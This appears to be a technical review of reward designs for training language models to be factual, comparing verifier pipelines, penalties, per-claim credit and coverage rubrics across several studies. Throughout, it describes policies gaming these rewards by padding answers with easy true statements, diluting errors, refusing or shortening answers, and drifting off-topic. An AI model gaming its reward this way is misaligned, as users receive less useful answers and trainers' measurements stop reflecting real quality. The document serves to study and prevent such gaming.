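Song and colleagues collected labels of that kind for 320 claims. All three annotators checked 50 of these claims and agreed unanimously on 82% of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama verifier, fine-tuned on verdicts from GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.841 against the human labels. This score is probably slightly too high, since the researchers also used those labels to choose which version of the verifier to keep.

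A larger problem is that the search results rarely settled whether a claim without support was false. Annotators found support for 176 of the 320 claims. The search results contradicted nine of the other 144 and were inconclusive for the remaining 135. The researchers investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too vague to check, and one had support on the full web page. Further searching on the other 12 found one weak contradiction.

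A VeriScore reward mostly penalises claims that search snippets fail to confirm, even if they are true. The supported claims read like encyclopaedia entries, while claims about causes, achievements or historical trends often lacked support. A policy trained on this reward could learn to avoid explanation and stick to facts that are easy to look up.

The source of evidence also affects the score. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search. The number of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with the number from the original SAFE, but the number of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82.

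### What verifier error does to a reward

Suppose answers A and B contain ten claims each, of which nine and eight are true. A verifier wrongly rejects 15% of true claims and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones. The expected scores are

$$A:\ \frac{9(0.85) + 1(0.20)}{10} = 0.785 \qquad\qquad B:\ \frac{8(0.85) + 2(0.20)}{10} = 0.72$$

The true gap of 0.10 has shrunk to 0.065. More importantly, the scores of individual answers vary around these averages. If errors are independent, A scores higher 54% of the time, B scores higher 23%, and they tie the other 23%. Breaking ties at random would rank the pair wrongly about 35% of the time. If each answer had four times as many claims and kept its share of true ones, this would fall to about 21%.

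Training can work despite a good deal of this noise, because A still scores higher than B more often than the reverse, and the updates add up over many groups. But the noise makes training slower and less stable, especially when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. An evaluator who knows the two error rates can correct a reported average for them.

Errors that recur are worse, because answers to the same question tend to share claims. If the verifier always rejects a true claim, every answer that includes it scores lower and the policy learns to leave it out. If the verifier always accepts a false claim, nothing discourages the policy from repeating it. Sampling more answers fixes neither problem. It is therefore worth checking before training how many mistakes a verifier makes and whether they cluster around certain topics or kinds of statement.

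### The cost of checking every claim

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. Automatic checking still cost Song and colleagues about $2.60 per answer ($1,038 for 400 answers) when they ran VeriScore on commercial models, so they fine-tuned open models for extraction and verification.

Scoring time is the other constraint, because GRPO needs every score before it can update the policy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. A training step with 64 prompts and eight answers to each requires 512 scores, which would take about 17 hours to compute one at a time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also aims to speed up the method.

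Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They send all sentences to the extractor at once, run the searches simultaneously and then verify all claims together. Several copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct do the extraction and verification. The trainer still has to pay for the hardware and the searches.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model with 235 billion parameters, describes a system that avoids much of this work by reusing verdicts. Different answers to the same medical question repeat many claims, so the system stores each verdict and applies it when the same claim, or one with nearly the same meaning, appears again. The share of claims with a stored verdict rose from below 40% early in training to around 80%, and external searches fell by about 85%. The drawback is that the system may treat two claims with slightly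 different drug doses as equivalent and apply one's verdict to the other.

The Baichuan team also replaced GPT-5 as the extractor with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, up from 30.5% before fine-tuning. The reward does not penalize a false claim among the other 27% unless an extracted claim overlaps with it.

### Simpler checks

A trainer can skip claim extraction and ask a verifier once whether anything in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents, as Chen, Asai and colleagues do. This takes less compute, and there is no list of claims to get wrong or pad. It also doesn't penalize inconclusive claims, which Song and colleagues found in large numbers. However, an answer with one false claim scores the same as an answer with ten.

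Another option is a small model trained to detect unsupported text, like the factuality model in Fine-Grained RLHF. General-purpose versions such as HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck take evidence and a statement, and score how well the evidence supports the statement. They run quickly and indicate where an error lies, but someone still has to supply the right evidence. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also note in *FARCA* that wording or irrelevant passages can mislead such models.

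The simplest way to check a claim is to ask the policy, or another model, whether it is true, without searching for evidence. This can overstate accuracy. Min and colleagues found that, without Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT accepted 90.1% of the claims in its own biographies, while human annotators found support for 58.3%. Today's models contain far more factual knowledge, but a model's judgement will always be least reliable on the subjects where it is most likely to hallucinate.

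Such a signal can still catch one type of error, where a model's output contradicts what it has learned. The Baichuan team looked for these errors by probing their model's knowledge separately. After factuality training, 44.9% of the model's false claims matched what it had learned. A reward based on the model's own knowledge would have scored those claims as correct, so it can supplement outside evidence but not replace it.

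### Dilution, and how Baichuan-M3 tried to prevent it

Even with a perfect verifier, a policy can raise its factual precision without removing any false claims. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, its error share is 20%. Adding ten easy, true statements reduces the share to 10% and raises the reward. The Baichuan team call this dilution. A strict penalty can have the opposite effect and train the policy to say as little as possible.

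The Baichuan-M3 team had trained an earlier model, Baichuan-M2, mainly on rubrics. Once that model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, and the risk of hallucination rose. For Baichuan-M3, the team kept a rubric score between 0 and 1 as the task reward and added a factuality penalty. A search agent consults medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

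To calculate the penalty, the system first converts claims into vectors that represent their meaning, groups those that are very similar and keeps one claim from each group. Repeating a true statement in different words therefore gains nothing. It then weights each remaining claim *k* by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. With *w_k* as the weight and *b_k* equal to 1 for a refuted or uncertain claim and 0 for a supported one, the penalty is

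$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\, b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The team intended the weights to make errors in core diagnostic statements count more than errors in marginal ones, but the weights probably do not do this. Every claim comes from some sentence in the answer, so a trivial claim that fills a sentence by itself should match that sentence almost perfectly and get a high weight. Grouping keeps paraphrases of one claim from diluting the penalty for errors, but ten different easy, true claims would still dilute it.

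The last component is a gate that switches the penalty on as the task reward rises:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

A weak answer receives almost no penalty, so the policy can learn to give good medical advice before it has to get every detail right. The table shows the effect on answers with an error share of 20%.

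| Task reward | Gate λ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.751 |

Because of the gate, a better answer with the same error share can earn a lower total reward between 0.80 and 0.90, where the penalty can grow faster than the task reward. This happens somewhere on the scale whenever the error share exceeds 8%. The policy can then raise its total reward by removing errors, as the team intended, or by doing the task slightly worse.

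The team tested the result on HealthBench and checked the claims in the answers:

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without factuality training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Factuality training cut the share of refuted claims by 48% and the share of uncertain claims by 43%, while lowering the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. This is a good tradeoff if the measurements are accurate. However, the evaluation used a more careful version of the pipeline that supplied the reward, with GPT-5 as the extractor and live searches, so it may miss some of the same errors. It also divided by the raw number of claims, without grouping them, so if the answers contained more claims after training, dilution could account for part of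 the improvement.

In another experiment, the team compared three rewards, starting from an intermediate version of the model. With the task reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate (the share of claims that are hallucinated, with uncertain ones counting half) rose to 0.08. A fixed penalty for the share of bad claims reduced hallucination but greatly lowered the HealthBench score. The full method reduced the rate to about 0.035 and kept the score near 0.665. It changed the grouping, the weights and the gate together, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of them helped. The gate most likely preserved the score, because it directly weakens the penalty on poor answers.

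### One number per answer, or credit for each claim

Checking every claim in an answer shows which ones failed. Averaging the verdicts into one score discards this information, and GRPO then gives every token in the answer the same advantage. The alternative is to apply each verdict to the tokens that state the claim.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares the same kind of feedback at different levels of detail, which Fine-Grained RLHF did not do. In its method, RLFH, the policy splits its own answer into statements and checks them against Wikipedia. It labels each statement on a five-step scale from correct to wrong, with intermediate labels for hedged and unverifiable statements, and rates how informative the statement is from 1 to 5. More informative statements earn larger rewards when true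 and larger penalties when false. Each statement's reward is applied at its last token, and PPO updates the policy.

The researchers trained two models on questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and measured average FActScore on that and two other datasets:

| When the reward arrives | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Once per answer | 0.651 | 0.647 |
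| After each sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| After each statement | 0.668 | 0.686 |

More precise feedback worked better for both models, but some of the gain came from answering less, since FActScore excludes refusals. Qwen responded to 73% of requests for biographies before training, 65% after training with one reward per answer, and 59% after training with one reward per statement. Llama's results on HotpotQA are more convincing because it answered every question, and its correct facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2 while incorrect ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

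Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, applied the idea to the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Their method, FSPO, uses HHEM to check each sentence against supplied Wikipedia passages. The reward combines the correctness of the final answer with the average sentence verdict. FSPO then flips the sign of the advantage for the tokens in any sentence whose verdict conflicts with it. If an answer has an advantage of +1.34 but one sentence contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence get −1.34. A true sentence in a poor answer also has its advantage flipped, from negative to positive.

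After FSPO training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On HaluEval-QA, where the model picks the correct one of two answers, it improved from 48.0%, about chance, to 83.0%. The baseline for both figures had no reinforcement learning. On HaluEval-QA, FSPO also did better than GRPO with the same factuality reward but no reversals, so the reversals seem to have helped.

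Reversing an advantage makes a wrong verdict more harmful. When the score is an average over ten claims, one mistake changes it by a tenth. In FSPO, one mistake can train the model in the wrong direction on a whole sentence. A sentence may also contain both a true and a false claim, so any single verdict on it would be partly wrong.

Xie and colleagues designed FARCA to deal with both problems. GPT-4o extracts individual claims from the reasoning and identifies the words each one came from. HHEM then gives each claim a score *r* between −1 (no support) and +1 (full support). To estimate whether this verdict is reliable, FARCA removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and checks the claim again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably did not depend on the evidence, so it gets a low weight *w*. The words behind the claim receive the advantage

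$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\, r\, |A|$$

Suppose the answer's advantage is +1 and a claim scores −0.8. If removing the evidence changes the score by 0.56, *w* is 0.88 and the claim's words get an advantage of −0.59. If the score does not change, *w* is 0.31 and they get +0.44, so an unreliable verdict weakens the original signal without reversing it. But a fabricated claim that no passage mentions will score close to −1 with or without the most relevant sentence, so FARCA may treat a correct verdict as unreliable and leave the fabrication with a positive advantage.

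The researchers compared FARCA with other methods on two models with 3 billion parameters. KnowRL gives one factuality reward for the whole reasoning text, while FaithRL works step by step. The table shows the average score on four hallucination benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO, rewarding only format and correct answers | 23.2 | 18.0 |
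| KnowRL | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| FaithRL | 23.6 | 18.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

FSPO did worse here than GRPO without any factuality reward, contrary to Li and Ng's results. This may be because the models were smaller or because the new implementation differed from the original. FARCA scored highest, but it beat plain GRPO by only 2.2 to 2.5 points. Removing either the link to individual words or the reliability weights from the Qwen version lowered its score by about one point. With Qwen, FARCA also beat GRPO by 10 points on the MATH-500 test, even though both methods used ordinary training on maths problems, so something other than factual credit may have contributed to its results.

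FSPO and FARCA both rely on questions that come with the right evidence, and their benchmarks mostly test short answers. RLFH is more relevant to long answers, and its switch from one reward per answer to one per statement added 0.017 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama. Someone training a model with a mediocre verifier should probably start with one reward per answer, because each verifier mistake does less damage that way, and switch to one per statement once the verifier has proved accurate on human-checked statements.

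## Adding scores for detail, coverage and relevance

Factual precision measures only whether the claims in an answer are true. If a user asks who Marie Curie was and the model replies "a physicist", the answer contains one claim, which is true, and scores 100%. Ten facts about Poland would also score 100%, even though they don't answer the question. A policy trained on precision alone can therefore earn a high reward by saying very little or by answering a different question.

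Each further score should prevent a specific way of getting a high reward for a poor answer. A score for detail level (the number of supported claims) makes very short answers less rewarding, and a relevance score makes it harder to get a high reward for true but off-topic statements. Only a coverage score would detect an answer that is long, accurate and on topic but misses the main point.

### Perfect precision without a useful answer

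Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, note that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score. In their tests, models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements easily exceeded 80% precision. Before the verifier checks the claims, their method drops any that follow from another and gives more weight to those that are surprising given facts true of almost anyone, such as "this person breathes". This makes precision harder to inflate, but it still doesn't require an answer to include any particular facts.

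Policies also learn to write less without being told to. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models with a reward of 1 if every claim in a long answer had support and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little information, but answers still got shorter. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The last column is the product of the other two.

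| Test | Share of claims supported | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a document) | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact (open questions) | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

Shorter answers are not always worse. On biographies, the model mostly stopped making false claims, and its answers contained slightly more true ones, even though it refused about 30% of the questions. On the other two tests, it also lost a lot of correct information. A trainer who records only the total number of claims cannot tell whether the model dropped mostly false claims or many correct ones too.

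The researchers tried two other ways to keep answers informative. The first rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer, capped at 1. Answers grew longer again, but this method had the lowest accuracy of those compared on all three tests, probably because it counted false claims as much as true ones. The second asked an LLM judge which answer was more informative, regardless of accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect the judge still preferred the shorter, more accurate answers.

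### Meta's three-part reward

Counting only supported claims avoids rewarding false ones, but the policy can still earn reward by changing the subject. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this in early experiments at Meta. When they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

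Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims, both counted by the faster version of VeriScore. The first term is approximately factual precision. The second term rewards detail, though each further claim adds less than the one before. The third term is μ if an LLM judge prefers the answer *y* to the original model's answer *y*_ref, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

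The researchers added 1 to *T* to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The change also discourages answers that state only a single safe fact. One true claim out of one earns 0.50, ten out of ten earn 0.91 and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the first term therefore favours answers with more claims when precision is equal, even if λ is zero.

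The reward favors detail only weakly, however. An answer with ten true claims out of ten still scores higher on the first term than one with thirty out of forty, which scores 0.73. With λ = 0.01, the second term narrows this gap by only 0.01. λ would have to exceed about 0.17 for the more detailed answer to score higher.

The next example compares a relevant answer to one padded with true statements that hardly address the question. It uses λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, and the figures are rounded.

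| | Relevant answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, *F* | 30 | 45 |
| All claims, *T* | 40 | 48 |
| Does the judge prefer it to the original model's answer? | Yes | No |
| Precision term | 0.732 | 0.918 |
| Detail term | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Relevance term | 0.100 | 0 |
| **Total reward** | **0.866** | **0.957** |

The padded answer scores higher, and would continue to do so until μ exceeded about 0.19. Almost all of its lead comes from the precision term, because padding reduces the proportion of the answer that is wrong.

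A short calculation shows which claims are worth adding. If a new claim has probability *p* of being supported, the expected change in the first term is

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}-\frac{F}{T+1}=\frac{p\,(T+1)-F}{(T+1)(T+2)}$$

This is positive when *p* is greater than *F*/(*T*+1). For the relevant answer above, the threshold is 73%. A platitude that is 95% likely to pass the check raises the expected reward, while a useful detail that is 60% likely to pass lowers it. The detail term reduces the threshold to 72% with λ = 0.01 and to 65% with λ = 0.1, so less certain claims can also raise the expected reward. The term is the same for important and trivial claims.

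Only the relevance term discourages padding, and it has no effect when the judge prefers all four answers in a group to the original model's answer, because they all gain μ and their advantages stay the same. The judge assesses general quality as well as relevance. Its verdict is yes or no, so an answer only slightly better than the original gets full credit.

### What each part of the reward did

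Chen, Kulikov and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had another model write 7,000 factual questions. They used 3,000 of the questions to teach Llama to reason before answering and the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning, with four answers to each question.

They then tested different versions of the reward on six benchmarks, including biographies, questions based on real user requests and prompts chosen because models often get them wrong. The original VeriScore counted the claims. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's to produce a win rate, where 50% means no overall change. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks.

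| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
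| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone did not reduce detail here. Supported claims increased and unsupported claims fell by more than half, but the judge preferred the original model's answers. Adding the detail score improved precision and detail further but lowered the win rate against the original model even more. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

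The size of the change is surprising, because at λ = 0.01 the bonus for making 38 supported claims instead of 30 is only about 0.002. The researchers report one result per setting, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

Replacing the detail score with the relevance score raised the win rate to 54.4%, but precision was 1.6 points lower than when training on precision alone. Using all three scores allowed some control over length, but at λ = 0.1 the win rate fell below 50% again and unsupported claims rose to 17.0.

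The headline model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward has no separate detail score. Its 23% increase in supported claims came from training on the other two terms. Its win rate ranged from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on the hard version of Factory, where precision improved most.

The relevance score also accounts for much of this model's advantage over a version trained with DPO. For the DPO training pairs, the researchers took two answers of similar length and preferred the one with higher precision. That version reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the headline model, but its win rate was only 37.8%, which is 16.6 points lower. GRPO with precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two thirds of the gap appeared only when the relevance score was added.

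The paper's sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show both the benefit and a remaining weakness. The original model wrote that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left out this and many other invented details, but it padded its answer with safe remarks, such as saying that the hospital, like many other healthcare facilities, played a critical role during the Covid-19 pandemic.

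Nobody checked these results by hand, because of the cost. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the VeriScore method in both training and testing, though with different models, so the policy may have learned to write claims that suit that method. Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the training and did not reproduce the gains. In their version, the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, and the relevance term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

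A trainer could instead judge the relevance of each claim. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a large model, describes such a score for long research answers. The method uses the same list of extracted claims to score both relevance and factuality, so the claims only need to be extracted once. This kind of score could identify the irrelevant claims in the padded answer above, which a single verdict on the whole answer cannot do.

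### Replacing a count with a list of points

Removing irrelevant claims still gives the policy no information about which facts are missing. Counting claims is a poor way to measure this, because some questions need three facts and others need thirty. *Beyond Precision* (2026) makes this criticism of measures such as F1@K, which expect a preset number of facts. The right number also depends on how much detail the user wants, and a count gives a minor date as much credit as the central fact.

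In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored answers against a checklist of facts for each question. To build the checklist, they sampled eight answers from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They kept the supported claims after removing duplicates and unimportant facts. One training score measured how many of these facts an answer included, and another penalised contradictions. A separate truthfulness model scored all the claims in the answer. None of these scores needed a search during training.

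The researchers tested different weights on Qwen2.5-14B. All versions of the reward also included a length penalty and a small score for general quality. In the table, precision and recall come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and the win rate comes from LongFact. Recall measures the number of supported claims against a target of 32.

| Factual scores in the reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
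|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

The win rate is measured against a base model without instruction training, so a figure near 95% is less impressive than it looks. Comparing the rewards with each other is still informative. Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most precise answers but the worst win rate. Adding the checklist restored recall and kept part of the gain in precision.

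In another of their comparisons, simply counting claims did surprisingly well. When training started from a model that had already learned to reason, a reward based on FActScore alone gave a win rate of 29.6% on LongFact. Adding a score for the number of claims raised it to 70.3%, while the checklist method reached 79.3%. A trainer who cannot produce a checklist for every question may therefore get much of the benefit from counting claims, provided that a precision score limits false ones.

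The checklist is also limited to facts that the base model already produced. If the model never mentions a drug's most serious side effect, the checklist won't include it, and leaving it out won't lower an answer's score.

### From Refuse to Richness

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, took their points from stronger models instead. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a rubric for every question, using a source document if there was one. A third model merged the two rubrics, removed duplicates and kept at most 25 points. Each point was either required or optional.

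Suppose a rubric has *r_t* required points and *o_t* optional ones, and an answer covers *r_c* and *o_c* of them. Its coverage score is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c < r_t \\[2mm] 0.8 & \text{if } r_c = r_t \text{ and } o_t = 0 \\[2mm] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c = r_t \text{ and } o_t > 0 \end{cases}$$

Optional points count only if the answer covers every required one. If a rubric has five required and four optional points, an answer that covers four required points and all the optional ones scores 0.64, while an answer that covers all five required points and two optional ones scores 0.90. Padding an answer with facts outside the rubric cannot raise this score.

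The researchers combined coverage with a strict grounding score *G*, which is 1 if no sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted and 0 otherwise. They compared five rewards:

- grounding only, *G*;
- an adaptation of Meta's reward, with *G* in place of precision and both λ and μ set to 0.1;
- grounding and coverage, 0.5*G* + 0.5*C*;
- a combined reward, 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*R*_rel, where *R*_rel is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's;
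- coverage only, *C*.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts. Half came with a document, and half came from real conversations between users and chatbots. They tested it on FACTS Grounding, LongFact and two versions of the FActScore biographies, one with the relevant Wikipedia text and one without. In the table, grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences. The last two columns average the two judges' published scores for FACTS Grounding.

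| Reward | Grounding, all tests | Coverage, all tests | Factual sentences per answer | Grounding, FACTS | Coverage, FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Adapted Meta reward | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Combined | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
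| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions required. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved both measures over the original model, but it improved grounding much less than rewarding grounding alone did.

The averages over all four tests need some care because one test, biographies without the Wikipedia text, accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.125 fall in Qwen's average coverage under the grounding-only reward. The original Qwen model scored about 0.39 for coverage on that test, while every trained version scored below 0.05, including the one trained only on coverage. DeepSeek, the other model in the study, started near 0.05 and showed no comparable fall. Something other than the choice of reward probably caused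 Qwen's drop, perhaps a difference in how the researchers ran the original model. The two judges also disagreed widely about the original Qwen model's coverage on biographies with the Wikipedia text, scoring it 0.82 and 0.36. FACTS Grounding has neither problem and shows the same tradeoff, so the main conclusion still holds.

The grounding measure is also hard on long answers. On FACTS Grounding, the original model wrote about 9.5 factual sentences per answer and the coverage-only model about 28. If every answer had the average length and errors were independent, the grounding scores would imply these error rates per sentence:

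| Reward | Implied share of faulty sentences |
|---|---|
| Original model | 8% |
| Grounding only | 4% |
| Combined | 3% |
| Coverage only | 5% |

These rough estimates suggest that coverage training gave the model many more chances to make a mistake without making each sentence less reliable. This matches what Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical answers. A reader of one long answer still sees more errors, so reporting both the share of faulty claims and the share of faulty answers is useful.

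Under the combined reward, an answer with no unsupported sentences earns at least 0.5, even if it covers nothing. One unsupported sentence limits an answer to 0.5, however much it covers. Grounding therefore has the most influence on the ranking when only some answers in a group have no unsupported sentences. But about four in five of the original model's answers had at least one, so many groups will contain no fully supported answer, and coverage will determine most of the ranking within them. Multiplying coverage by grounding would give all those answers zero, and the researchers found that rewards of this kind transferred poorly to other tasks.

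Two tests measured transfer to tasks unlike the factual questions. CL-bench uses a checklist for each task to assess whether a model can learn from material in the prompt and apply it. The creative-writing test measures how often a judge prefers the model's writing to a fixed competitor's.

| Reward | Qwen, CL-bench | Qwen, creative writing | DeepSeek, CL-bench | DeepSeek, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
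| Original model | 0.126 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Adapted Meta reward | 0.131 | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.135 | 0.180 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Combined | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Coverage only | 0.159 | 0.376 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

The ranking from the factual tests largely reversed here. Grounding alone, which had been the best reward for avoiding unsupported sentences, did worst. Coverage alone did best with Qwen and almost tied with the combined reward with DeepSeek. CL-bench suits models trained to meet checklists, but creative writing has no such checklist. A policy that learns to avoid unsupported statements may become too cautious for tasks that require invention.

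The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in the same way. On the factual tests, rewarding grounding alone raised grounding (the share of fully supported answers) from 0.206 to 0.512 but cut coverage from 0.364 to 0.163. The combined reward reached 0.382 for grounding and 0.461 for coverage. Rewarding grounding and coverage without relevance gave higher grounding, at 0.499, and almost the same coverage, but creative writing got worse. The relevance score therefore seems to have protected general quality but lowered grounding.

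In early DeepSeek runs with the grounding-only reward, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The penalty prevented the most extreme shortening, but the final grounding-only model still wrote less than half as many factual sentences as the original.

Both models are small, and the tests used rubrics from the same kind of pipeline as the training. If GPT-5.4 and Gemini both omit an important point from the rubrics, neither the reward nor the test will account for it.

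### Coverage without enough precision

A trainer who adds a coverage score must still penalise unnecessary and false content. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the kind of medical rubric training that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, then tried several fixes. Their precision score is stricter than factual precision because it counts a sentence only if that sentence is correct and needed to meet the rubric.

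To decide whether a sentence is necessary, the FORK method divides one unit of credit for each rubric criterion equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third of a unit. A sentence that meets two criteria by itself gets two units. An LLM grader then sets the minimum credit that a sentence needs. Repetition therefore lowers the score, but a strict minimum could reject all three sentences, leaving none to make the point.

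The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The overall-preference reward came from an LLM that compared each answer with the original model's and considered coverage, necessity and correctness.

| Reward | Coverage | Necessary and correct sentences | Length in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
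| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Rewarding coverage alone made answers almost four times as long, and the judge nearly always preferred the original model's answers. Adding "necessary" and "factually correct" to the rubric hardly helped, because they were only two criteria on a longer list, and once an answer had failed them, further padding or errors didn't lower its score any further. When every sentence was scored, removing each bad sentence improved the reward.

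The policy trained with the overall-preference reward came close to FORK on win rate, but its answers covered fewer of the required points. The win rate somewhat favours this policy, since it was trained on the same kind of comparison. FORK's correctness check relies on a language model's own judgement, without a search. Someone trying to reduce hallucination should replace it with a check against evidence.

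*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same problem in clinical consultations. Coverage rose by five points during training, while appropriateness fell by 28 points on criteria that the reward did not include. This happened in every training run and at both model sizes.

Training can reduce fabrication without reducing coverage when a full source is available. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about long records of user behaviour. The reward scored each answer against the original text for fabrication, omissions, wrong dates, faulty reasoning and completeness. Fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% on 1,000 test questions, while completeness stayed at about 91.5%. Human reviewers found similar trends. Open-ended questions are harder to score because no single document determines what a complete answer should contain.

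### Warning signs during training

A trainer can catch most of these problems by regularly testing the policy on a fixed set of questions and recording length, supported claims, unsupported claims and win rate against the original model. Reading a few answers at each check also helps, since a reader can easily spot general statements and repetition that are hard to see in averages.

| Warning sign | What the policy may be doing | Score to add or change |
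|---|---|---|
| Answers get shorter, and supported claims fall while precision rises | Leaving out true information to avoid mistakes | Coverage, or a count of supported claims if there is no rubric |
| Supported claims rise while the win rate falls | Padding with true statements that don't address the question | Relevance, preferably for each claim |
| General statements replace names, dates and specific explanations | Choosing claims that almost always pass the check | Coverage of specific points, or less credit for obvious facts |
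| The same fact appears in several forms | Diluting errors through repetition | Factual precision after removing duplicate claims |
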